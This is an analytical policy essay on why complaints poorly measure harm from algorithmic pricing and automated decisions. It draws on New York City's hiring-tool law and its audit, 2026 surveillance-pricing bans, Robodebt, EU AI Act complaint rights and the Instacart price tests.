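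Car insurers later used credit scores to set premiums, because customers with lower scores tend to make more claims. This use met more resistance. *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (Kiviat, 2019) examines whether policymakers accepted accurate prediction as a sufficient reason to charge someone more. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, Kiviat studied records of debates and investigations by states, Congress and professional bodies, including 28 hours of testimony.

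Insurers argued from "actuarial fairness", the idea that a company may fairly use any data that predict a customer's claims. Policymakers asked whether the customer deserved the higher price. They objected when a low score came from something other than bad behaviour, and sought exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child. A clearer explanation of the formula would not have satisfied them, because their objection was not that the scores were hard to understand.

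These exceptions protect some people but leave credit-based pricing as the default for everyone else. A widow can ask the insurer to disregard the year her husband died, but someone whose score is low after years of badly paid work may have no single event to point to. The Society Pages asks who will be protected if people think such algorithms are unfair only to those they consider good.

In its 2026 draft, the FTC takes a position close to the insurers'. It says that premiums must depend on individual characteristics to "properly reflect the risk", and offers the existing disclosure rules for credit and insurance as a model for other markets. This is weak evidence that a disputed practice has become normal, because the FTC was not ruling on credit scores in particular and is a different body from the legislatures and insurance regulators in Kiviat's study. A better test would compare decisions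 by the same state regulators over several decades.

The FTC also should not assume that people approve of a practice because it has existed for a long time. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans about how fair it was for car insurers and lenders to use different kinds of data, from credit scores to web browsing history. Respondents made strong moral distinctions between the kinds of data, even after learning that the data predicted claims or missed payments. Customers may well expect an insurer to set individual premiums and still object to some of the data it uses to do so.

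### Bans on personalized pricing in 2026

While the FTC was drafting a disclosure policy, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey went further and banned surveillance pricing, though their bans differ in breadth. New Jersey's law, signed in July, bans the practice for groceries and gives shoppers the right to sue, according to accounts linked in EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. Seattle followed in October with the first city ban.

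On 12 November, the New York City Council voted 44–5 to bar businesses from using an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same good or service. The city could fine a company up to $1,000 for each violation. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote. The bill becomes law if the mayor signs it or takes no action within 30 days, and 44 votes are more than enough to override a veto.

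New York State's bill has moved more slowly. Campbell (2026) reported in *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* that the legislature approved a ban in June. On 13 November the bill was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, according to Smalley. Supporters feared that Hochul would weaken it by using an unusual power to negotiate changes after the vote. They had some reason to be nervous about her decisions on bills in general. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, counted 21 vetoes in one batch of 61 bills that month.

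These laws are the clearest evidence that official standards don't simply follow what companies do. New York's legislators voted for a ban when the state already required a notice, so they had come to see disclosure as too weak. They and the other lawmakers acted even though, as Smalley notes, there was limited public evidence of how widely companies used the practice. The New York City Council relied partly on a whistleblower's claim that a ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone battery was low.

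*Privacy Nicks* would recommend acting this early, but the timing limits what we can learn from the bans. Most shoppers had never knowingly paid a personalized price, so they had not had the chance to get used to one. Lawmakers were responding to a practice that seemed new to the public, whatever its actual age. We cannot tell from their votes how they would judge it if customers had seen individual prices on every shelf for 20 years. Credit-based insurance is closer to that situation, and the debate there was largely about exceptions.

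A ban has an advantage over the FTC's approach if habits change. New York City's bill defines the offence by what the company does with personal data. A court would not have to ask whether customers expected it, so a company could not defend itself by showing that everyone else did the same. Legislators could still change the law later, but they would have to do it openly, with a vote.

### Why demand-based pricing stayed lawful

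The same wave of laws left most demand-based pricing alone. The obvious explanation is familiarity, since people had paid variable fares for decades before they heard of personalized ones. Another is that lawmakers object specifically to charging people differently because of who they are. Familiar practices mostly vary with demand and the new ones with the customer, so both explanations predict much the same laws. To separate them, we need cases where a new practice treats everyone alike or an old one does not:

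| | Everyone pays the same at a given time | The price depends on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Ride-hailing surges: the FTC accepts them as normal | Loyalty discounts: New York City exempts them. Insurance premiums: the FTC accepts them |
| **Unfamiliar** | Rapid price changes on digital shelf tags: New York State's bill leaves the tags lawful | Individual grocery prices set by algorithm: several states and cities ban them |

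Digital price tags are evidence against the idea that familiarity alone explains which practices lawmakers ban. They let a supermarket change its prices within minutes, which few shoppers are used to, yet New York's legislators declined to ban them. Familiarity does seem to matter when prices depend on the customer. Loyalty schemes can use as much personal data as any pricing algorithm, but New York City's bill protects them, along with discounts for students and veterans. In this small sample, lawmakers have been most willing to ban new practices that set prices according to the customer.

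There are other possible explanations for the pattern. Loyalty discounts lower prices and customers choose to join the programs, so legislators may have exempted them on principle. Supermarkets may have lobbied harder over equipment they had already bought. Shops can also use digital tags for ordinary price changes, so a legislator could reasonably prefer to ban the misuse rather than the tags.

The reason for a price also matters. A ride-hailing company can say that a surge reflects a shortage of drivers that affects everyone nearby, and an insurer can say that a risky driver costs more to cover. A shop that raises a price because it thinks the customer will pay can't offer either kind of justification. Kahneman and colleagues found the same distinction in ordinary shopping, where people accept a firm passing on its costs but object to it exploiting a customer's need.

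The FTC's examples of unacceptable pricing follow this distinction closely. They include a hotel that charges a guest more because it infers that they are travelling to a funeral, and a shop that raises the price of security cameras for someone who was recently the victim of a crime. Neither customer costs more to serve or has done anything to deserve the higher price. The policymakers in Kiviat's insurance study would probably have objected too, even if the data accurately predicted what these customers would pay.

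If this is the main reason for the bans, they may last longer than a reaction to novelty would, because a funeral guest does not deserve a higher price any more when the practice is common. But the treatment of discounts leaves a way around the bans. A shop could raise its listed price for everyone and then use personal data to give most customers discounts of different sizes. InfoLawGroup reports that from July 2027, companies in Connecticut will have to display a notice when they have used personal data to increase a price. A shop might try to avoid that notice by describing all its individual prices as discounts, and its customers might not object, since people generally like discounts.

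New York City's exemption covers only genuine, transparent discounts, and the FTC has long treated a reduction from an inflated price as deceptive, so either the city or the FTC could challenge such a scheme. But someone would first have to find the violation, as with the city's law on automated hiring tools. To prove that hardly anyone paid the listed price, an investigator would need records of what many customers paid, and each shopper has only their own receipt.

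## Complaint records and audits: what complaints miss

A shopper with a single receipt cannot recognise a sham discount and so has no reason to report one. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divided the path from an injury to a dispute into three stages: naming, blaming and claiming. People name an experience when they recognise that it has hurt them. They blame when they hold someone at fault and think something might be done about it, and they claim when they ask that person or company for a remedy. A refusal turns the claim into a dispute. Most injuries never become disputes, and those that drop out usually do so early, before any institution has a record of them.

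One of their examples is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. The disease became a basis for compensation only when they saw their condition as a problem. They had noticed the symptom but treated it as part of the job, which is very close to normalization. Felstiner and colleagues offer the case as an illustration, without data on what the workers thought.

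Naming covers both noticing an effect and seeing it as an injury. Opacity interferes with the first and habituation with the second, so it helps to count them separately:

complaints = people harmed × share who notice × share who judge it wrong × share who identify someone responsible × share who file

Each share is a fraction of the people who got through the step before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pricing method harms 100,000 people. A fifth of them notice (20,000), half of those judge it wrong (10,000), 40% of those work out who is responsible (4,000), and 5% of those file a complaint. The agency receives 200 complaints. Small changes to the example give these results:

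| Invented scenario | People harmed | Notice | Judge it wrong | Identify someone | File | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 20% | 50% | 40% | 5% | 200 |
| Harm halves | 50,000 | 20% | 50% | 40% | 5% | 100 |
| People get used to the practice | 100,000 | 20% | 25% | 40% | 5% | 100 |
| The company hides the practice better | 100,000 | 1% | 50% | 40% | 5% | 10 |
| Harm doubles while people get used to it | 200,000 | 20% | 25% | 40% | 5% | 200 |

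Complaints fall to 100 if the company harms half as many people, but also if its customers get used to the practice. They fall to 10 if the company hides the practice better, and an official who saw only the totals might mistake this for a great improvement.

A survey of people who know about the practice could distinguish habituation from a real fall in harm, because half of them would still call it wrong in one case and only a quarter in the other. If the practice is hidden, the people affected don't know there is anything to judge, so someone would have to examine the company's decisions directly instead.

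When complaints are extremely rare, opacity is a more likely explanation than repeated exposure. In the experiment by Pillai and colleagues, repetition softened judgments of corporate wrongdoing by less than two points out of 100. Years of real exposure may have a larger effect, but a company can reduce the share of people who notice a practice from nearly everyone to nearly no one just by removing a message from its app.

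The formula simplifies how complaints arise. The shares can affect one another, because one person's complaint may reach the newspapers and make thousands of others notice. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that use or cite the three stages, describes a less linear process, in which the people someone talks to about a problem help to shape it. The formula also leaves out complaints from people who have suffered no harm.

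The first two terms are hard to measure because, as Felstiner and colleagues recognised, asking people about a problem can make them aware of it. A researcher who asks shipyard workers about their breathing may cause them to notice a symptom, and a survey about hiring software tells people that such software exists. Researchers can sometimes avoid this by inspecting records, such as loan documents that show which house buyers have unfair loans.

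### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City began to enforce a law on software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The law, New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend candidates. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website.

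At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use it and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates may ask for an alternative selection process, but the law does not require the employer to offer one. If the employer has not published what data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long it keeps them, it must provide this information within 30 days of a candidate's written request. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

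For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. The city's rules include a worked example that pools data from several employers that had already used the tool. Together, the employers selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), which gives a ratio of 0.84. American employment lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

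The rules also narrow the law's reach by covering a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software but have different duties, depending on how each describes its own decisions, and candidates cannot check those descriptions.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), DCWP's guide for the public, asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, details of the job, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. Applicants who received no notice have the best grounds for a complaint, but they are the least likely to know the tool's name or even that a tool was used.

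The department handles only complaints about missing audits and notices. It refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Its complaint count would therefore be a poor measure of how many people think software rejected them unfairly, even if everyone knew how to complain.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the department's commissioner at the time told the City Council in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number of complaints under the law. Mayuga promised to maintain "a culture of compliance" through education. She also said that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the city had passed the law but given the department no new resources for the task.

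The New York State Comptroller audited how the department enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results that December. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement system ineffective. The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's phone line for questions and complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

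Accounts of the audit are less precise about genuine complaints. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) says only that there were very few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports two in two years. It also reports that three of 12 test calls went to the right place, which agrees with the 75% failure rate.

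Misrouting alone can't explain so few complaints. If only a quarter of complaints got through and two arrived, people had filed about eight. Twelve calls are a small sample, so the true rate could be lower, but even if only one complaint in 20 got through, people would have filed about 40 in a city with millions of workers. People could also complain online, though the auditors found the instructions unclear. Unless almost no employer was breaking the law, nearly all the people who had grounds to complain must never have tried.

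The department had some evidence on that point from its own review of 32 companies, which did not depend on what applicants noticed. It found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Some concerned the quality of the bias audits or the independence of the auditors, and others concerned the data or the public posting. The violations were not proven, and several may have involved the same company. Still, both reviews covered the same companies, so the gap must come from how the reviewers worked. The department had not used its own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. So an agency can miss most violations even when it looks for them without waiting for complaints.

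The 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had posted bias audits, so they were making some effort to comply. Neither review could show what other employers were doing.

### Employers that posted nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audits and notices in the autumn of 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

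The roughly 95% of employers for which no audit was found were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use hiring software, may use it in a way that falls outside the rules, or may have put the audit where nobody could find it. Some may also have sent their notices by email, as the law allows. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can count employers that comply but not those that don't. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York.

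Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In a companion study, people in the auditing business said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with poor results before the students began their search. Its reasons are unknown, but publishing a bad ratio could help someone sue, and that may well be a bigger risk than the fine for a missing audit.

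Applicants would struggle to notice any of this. Students who failed to find an audit had clicked through an average of 19 pages. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the organisations involved, reports the researchers' suggestion that employers upload their audits to a central database. This would make it easier to compare audits and spot missing ones, but investigators would still need to find out which employers used the software without declaring it.

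Accounts differ on how far the city could have done this itself. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law permits proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The text of the law partly supports the Comptroller's reading, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations and does not require a complaint first.

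The New York record suggests that opacity and poor intake explain the low number of complaints much better than habituation does. If applicants had gradually got used to hiring software, complaints should have started higher and then declined. Instead, they were close to zero from the beginning, and *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints when it was published. Applicants who never received a notice also had little chance to get used to a particular tool. Many may be resigned to rejection by software in general, but it would take a survey to find out.

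### Changes in enforcement during 2026

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including clearer filing instructions and better tracking. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Its position is hard to defend because an agency with two complaints and a weak review of 32 websites would have little evidence of non-compliance no matter how common it was.

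Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the FTC, took over as commissioner in early 2026. By April the law firm Gibson Dunn was warning companies of a change (*New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026)). The department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), and it supported the city's pricing ban, which it is to enforce. In October, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws (The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026)).

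The department has begun to look for violations itself in related fields. DCWP (2026) announced citywide inspections of employment agencies in February and sent compliance notices to more than 270 businesses. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the research division helped recover $131.5 million for food delivery workers. Both actions used methods that could work for hiring software, though neither concerned bias audits. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

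These changes may make the complaint figures harder to interpret. If the department repairs its telephone line and publicises the law, complaints should rise even if employers behave better. An official who treated the rise as a sign of growing harm would again be mistaking the number of complaints for the amount of harm.

### Complaints about pay and safety

Workers who have not been paid for overtime can notice the harm more easily than applicants rejected by software, because the workers know their hours and can read their payslips. Yet they seldom go to the authorities. In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) surveyed shop and food service workers and found that 38% had experienced violations of labour standards. Of those, 26.5% had complained, mostly to a manager, and 1.4% had reported the violation to a state or federal agency.

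Weil and colleagues attribute the gap to fear of retaliation. Unionized workers were about eight times as likely to complain to the government, perhaps because a union protects them or explains how to complain, though workers who join unions may already be readier to complain. In the formula, workers who stay silent out of fear drop out mainly at the last step. Most have noticed the problem and know who is responsible, so their silence is poor evidence that they have come to accept underpayment.

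David Weil and Amanda Pyles drew attention to this gap in 2005, in an article comparing complaints with actual conditions under two American laws, one on wages and hours and one on workplace safety. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, which covers the same two laws, reports that complaint rates varied greatly between industries and that compliance explained only a relatively small part of the variation.

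An agency that uses complaints to decide where to send inspectors may therefore send them to the wrong places. Suppose a unionised industry has 1,000 violations and 4% of them lead to complaints, while an industry without unions has 5,000 violations and 0.5% of them do. The agency receives 40 complaints from the first and 25 from the second. If it assigns inspectors in proportion to complaints, more than 60% will go to the unionised industry, which has a sixth of the violations.

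Rutgers SMLR's *A Roadmap for Strategic Enforcement* (2020), which examines labour enforcement in San Francisco, uses Weil and Pyles's work to sort industries into four groups, according to whether complaints and violations are each high or low. An agency that relies on complaints will overlook the industries with many violations and few complaints. To identify them, it needs an estimate of violations that is independent of complaints, such as a survey of workers or inspections of randomly chosen firms. New York has no such estimate for hiring software, so nobody can say which group its employers belong in.

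Complaints may fall far short of the number of violations. NELP, an American group that campaigns for workers' rights, says in *Delivering $15* (2015) that 130 cases of overtime violations go unaddressed for every investigation that starts with a complaint. The survey by Weil and colleagues implies that about 70 workers experience violations for every one who reports to an agency. The two figures are roughly compatible because they measure different things and agencies do not investigate every report.

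Complaints still carry some information. *Complaint-driven regulation* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) found that local industries with higher injury rates also tended to produce more complaints. People can often see a missing guard rail or an injured colleague, which may make safety complaints more reliable than complaints about hidden software. How much an agency relies on complaints is also partly a matter of policy, even among agencies that deal with similar workplaces. Complaints started 78% of inspections by the federal Wage and Hour Division in 2004, but only 19% of those by the federal workplace safety agency between 2006 and 2016.

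### Robodebt: objections that changed nothing

The formula does not cover what happens after a complaint reaches an official. Under the Australian government's Robodebt scheme, hundreds of thousands of people received demands for money. Many objected loudly, but the scheme continued for years.

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight. From 2015, first in a pilot and then on a large scale, the government compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. When the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the system divided the annual figure evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result.

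A hypothetical person earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lost the job, and then correctly reported no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging the year's earnings of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 each, so the person appears to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. To disprove the debt, they might have to find old payslips from an employer that had since closed.

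The practice was much less opaque than a hidden price. People received a letter, knew which agency had sent it and often knew that the amount was wrong, even if they could not follow the calculation. By early 2017 there was a public campaign called #NotMyDebt, heavy press coverage and a Senate inquiry. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings or apply them to anyone else. Tribunal decisions at that level were not public, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily find out about them.

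Even earlier, in 2014, lawyers in the social services department had advised officials that averaging in this way would not be lawful without a change in legislation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated in 2017 and recommended improvements to the system without deciding whether it was legal. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman.

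The government did not concede that a debt calculated this way was invalid until November 2019, when a case was before the Federal Court. By then it had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 430,000 people and collected about A$750 million. The royal commission, which reported in 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Repeated objections failed partly because the agency could treat each one as a dispute about a single debt. When someone produced the right payslips, staff corrected that person's debt and left the method alone, much as a successful moderation appeal may restore one post without fixing the software. The number of corrected debts could even make the process seem to work. An agency learns that a method is faulty only if someone with the authority to stop it adds up the corrections.

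Officials may have been slow to act partly because they were used to averaging. They defended it as a long-standing practice, and staff had used it before, though on a smaller scale and usually with more checking. But the government also expected large savings, and senior officials had reason to avoid a legal answer that would end the scheme. Those motives are enough to explain the delay, even if nobody had come to see unlawful debts as normal. Officials already had plenty of complaints, so more would probably not have helped.

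### Complaint rights under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets people complain about AI systems but does not make enforcement depend on complaints. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act may complain to the national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products and AI systems follow the rules. The complainant need not be a victim. Since few applicants notice anything to complain about, a union or consumer group that had tested a hiring tool could complain on behalf of applicants who had never heard of it.

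Article 85 of the EU AI Act gives complainants a fairly weak right. The authority must take a complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision. EU data protection law is stronger because it requires the authority to tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their case. Someone whose complaint concerns personal data can use both routes.

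A further provision requires organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about people, for example in hiring or granting credit, to tell those people so. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by such a decision can then demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In New York, a candidate can ask about the data behind a hiring tool but has no right under the hiring law to learn why it rejected them. The European right still depends on the notice, because people are unlikely to ask for an explanation if an employer breaks the rule and doesn't tell them it used such a system.

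Authorities can act without a complaint. They may demand a provider's technical documentation and, under strict conditions, the source code. Providers must also report serious incidents themselves. How much the authorities use these powers will depend on their staff and priorities, as it did in New York. Governments had until August 2025 to name the authorities, and many missed the deadline.

The right to complain under Article 85 of the Act applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. The postponement would leave Article 85 in place but give people much less to complain about. An employee could already report software that infers workers' emotions, which the Act has banned since February 2025 except for medical or safety reasons. But a rejected applicant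 who suspected a scoring tool was responsible might have to wait until the end of 2027 before the employer had any duty under the Act to say so.

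## Case studies of discovery: which institutions resist drift

When nobody has a duty to disclose a system, critics have to find it before they can object to it. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns to make an organisation give up an algorithm that critics considered harmful. They started with cases they knew, searched three databases of AI incidents and asked experts for more. Most of these cases came from the United States and Europe, so they looked for others elsewhere. They kept cases with enough public documents to reconstruct a timeline, and stopped adding cases when they were no longer finding new themes. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems by the time of the study.

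Some campaigns began when people learned that a system existed. Pittsburgh tested predictive policing software for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Students at Carnegie Mellon University then filed a records request and found that the city had not meaningfully consulted the communities it policed with the software. They could object to the lack of consultation without proving that the software had ever made a bad prediction.

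Other campaigns began with the harm. In Arkansas, a new algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. Nobody in the state could explain the cut to one recipient, who asked officials to turn the algorithm off and go back to assessments by people. Existing recipients knew how many hours they had received before, but someone who first applied after the change would have had no earlier figure to compare and might have taken the algorithm's answer as normal. Arkansas gave up the system three years later, after a state court ruled against it.

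The 24 abandoned systems make up 60% of the study's cases, but the study cannot show what share of all harmful systems organisations abandon. A system could enter the study only after critics had found it, campaigned against it and left a public record. Twenty-four systems would be 24% of the total if 100 harmful systems were in use and 0.24% if there were 10,000, and the sample would look the same in either case. Johnson and colleagues do not present their cases as a complete list. They also counted a system as abandoned if at least one organisation had dropped it, so the total includes software that some police departments gave up and others kept. Few owners explained their decisions in public, and the researchers suspect that finances or shareholders sometimes played a part.

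### The Instacart price tests

Instacart advertised its price-experiment software to retailers on its own website, so the experiments were never entirely secret. But outsiders could not see how the experiments changed a particular shopper's bill.

Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and the nonprofit news organisation More Perfect Union ran five tests in September 2025, covering three Safeway stores and two Target stores. In four of them, volunteers joined an hour-long video call, chose the same store and added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets. They sent in screenshots of the prices but bought nothing. For the fifth test, volunteers sat together in a conference room in Washington. The results looked the same as those from the video calls, so the shoppers' locations probably did not explain the price differences.

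At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93. Shoppers fell into groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. A Target in Saint Paul had seven such groups. One shopper with the lowest total still saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots. In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found signs of similar experiments at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

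A single shopper could not have found this pattern, and even two friends comparing phones might have missed it. In Seattle, a box of Wheat Thins cost $3.99 for 8% of shoppers, $4.31 for another 8%, $4.69 for 22% and $4.89 for 62%. The chance that two shoppers picked at random saw the same price is the sum of the squares of those shares:

0.08² + 0.08² + 0.22² + 0.62² ≈ 0.45

Nearly half of all pairs of friends would have found no difference. Five friends would all have seen the same price about 9% of the time. Friends who did find a difference would still have had to rule out that the price had changed between checks, or that they had looked at different branches or box sizes.

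All the volunteers at the Seattle store could buy a box of saltine crackers for $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69, depending on the shopper. Anyone who looked only at their own screen would have seen a reassuringly good discount.

Groundwork Collaborative printed Instacart's reply alongside the results. Instacart said only ten retail partners ran such tests, the tests were short and random, and "most customers see the standard price". It also said retailers set their own prices, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's published prices and added its own charge. It had been testing how large to make that charge.

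The investigators had a weaker answer to Instacart's remark about the standard price. In slides for a United Nations working group in February 2026, Groundwork Collaborative and its partners countered it with their finding that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price, but both statements can be true. If $4.89 was the standard price for Wheat Thins, most shoppers saw it and the rest got a reduction. The 92% also comes from the Seattle store alone. At a Target in Ohio, nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, which were 38 cents apart.

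The slides also cite patents that describe grouping customers by age, income and past purchases. Instacart said the patents used broad language to keep its options open. The patents are evidence that the company had considered grouping customers this way, but the test results gave no sign that it was doing it.

Consumer Reports published the findings on 9 December 2025, and Instacart ended the tests 13 days later. In between, at least 12 members of Congress wrote to the company or the FTC, and Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an investigation (Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*). Consumer Reports' petition, *Investigate Instacart's AI pricing of groceries* (2025), collected more than 42,000 names. In the same two weeks, Instacart agreed to refund $60 million in an unrelated FTC case about delivery fees and subscriptions, which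 gave it another reason to avoid attention. Instacart declined to say how many customers the tests had affected (Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025)).

The speed of the reaction suggests that shoppers had been unaware of the tests rather than used to them. The researchers had also surveyed 2,240 American adults that September, before the tests became public. Of those who had used Instacart in the past year, 72% did not want it to charge different users different prices for any reason, according to James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*. They already had a standard for judging the tests but lacked the information to apply it.

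### What an institution needs in order to notice

The investigators had three advantages over an ordinary shopper. They judged Instacart by the rule that everyone should pay the same, whatever online shops usually do. They could collect data from many screens, and they could start without a complaint. An institution without such a rule may examine a practice and see nothing unusual. It can't confirm a suspicion without the data, and it may never investigate if it has to wait for a complaint.

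The New York State Comptroller had all three in the audit of the city's hiring law. The tribunal that ruled against Robodebt had a firm legal standard, but it saw one debt at a time. Most institutions are likewise strong in some respects and weak in others:

| Institution | Standard that does not follow custom | Access to data | Reason to look before a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Weak: they notice what surprises them | What appears on their own screens | Weak |
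| Journalists and consumer groups | Strong for a campaign, variable for the press | Volunteers, leaks and public records | Strong while the subject is news |
| External auditors | Strong if they fix the test in advance | Often depends on the owner | Strong if they choose the subject |
| Regulators with their own powers of inquiry | Depends on the statute | Strong | Depends on the leadership |
| Courts | Strong, unless the legal test asks what people expect | Strong once a case begins | None |
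| Legislatures | They can write one | Mostly other people's findings | Public concern |

### Users, reporters and researchers

Users sometimes find problems that a company's own tests missed. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's software cropped it to show only the researcher, who is white. Other users tried different pictures, compared results and posted evidence for and against racial bias. Twitter had tested the software for bias before launch, but people were using it in ways its team had not foreseen. The company promised to work on the problem and later stopped using the software to crop pictures.

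In another case that Shen and colleagues cite, a team spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image captioning system. After launch, users pointed out that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

These audits depend on somebody being surprised. Users of Booking.com began examining its ratings because the scores did not match what they expected. If they had got used to inflated ratings, they would have had no reason to look into them. It also helps if anyone can repeat the test. A Twitter user could upload another picture in seconds, but a job applicant cannot apply again under a different name and compare the answers.

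Even a successful complaint may do little for the public. Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked worse for people with darker skin, and the company responded only after a post about the problem spread widely. It invited the post's author to a private call. He came away believing Zoom was serious about the problem, but nobody else learned what the company had promised to do. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations were much less likely to fix or drop a system when they settled the matter privately.

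Reporters can turn a local dispute into a problem for someone with authority. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting software to predict which children were at risk of maltreatment. After the Associated Press published a story about such software, one of the state's senators contacted the department to ask about racial bias, and two weeks after the story the department decided to stop using its tool. But it is harder to interest an editor in a practice that has been ordinary for ten years than in one that began last month, so journalism is probably better at catching sudden changes than slow ones.

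A consumer group can keep returning to a subject that no longer makes headlines, but it has a stake in the answer. When the FTC sent new orders to nine companies in October 2026, Groundwork Collaborative's *Statement From Groundwork's Lindsay Owens on FTC's Personalized Pricing Inquiry* (2026) accused them of "spying on shoppers" before any of them had answered. The group had already investigated nearly all of the nine, which suggests that it is good at choosing where to look. But a campaign that would keep its standard as a practice became common might also keep it when the evidence changed.

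Academic and other external auditors can reduce that risk by choosing their test before they see the results. The Gender Shades audit compared the accuracy of commercial facial recognition across races and genders, and many organisations cited it when they later suspended sales or use of the technology. External auditors can also act before a system goes into service. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers asked home care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients, then used the assessments to estimate how a proposed algorithm would change those patients' care.

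Missouri's auditors needed the nurses because they had no realistic data of their own. That workaround wasn't available in Jordan, where the government uses an algorithm to decide who receives cash assistance and has refused to say which indicators of poverty the algorithm takes into account. An auditor who doesn't know the inputs can't vary them to see what changes. Employers covered by New York's hiring law must allow an audit, but they choose and pay the auditor themselves.

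### Regulators, courts and legislatures

A regulator can order companies to hand over information that volunteers have to piece together. In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies that supply pricing tools and advice to hand over documents under Section 6(b), which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. By January 2025, staff had reviewed material from six of them, including Mastercard, McKinsey and the software company Revionics. The FTC (2025) reported that the suppliers had at least 250 clients between them, including grocers, clothes shops and online casinos. Several suppliers said their tools raised revenue by 2 to 5%.

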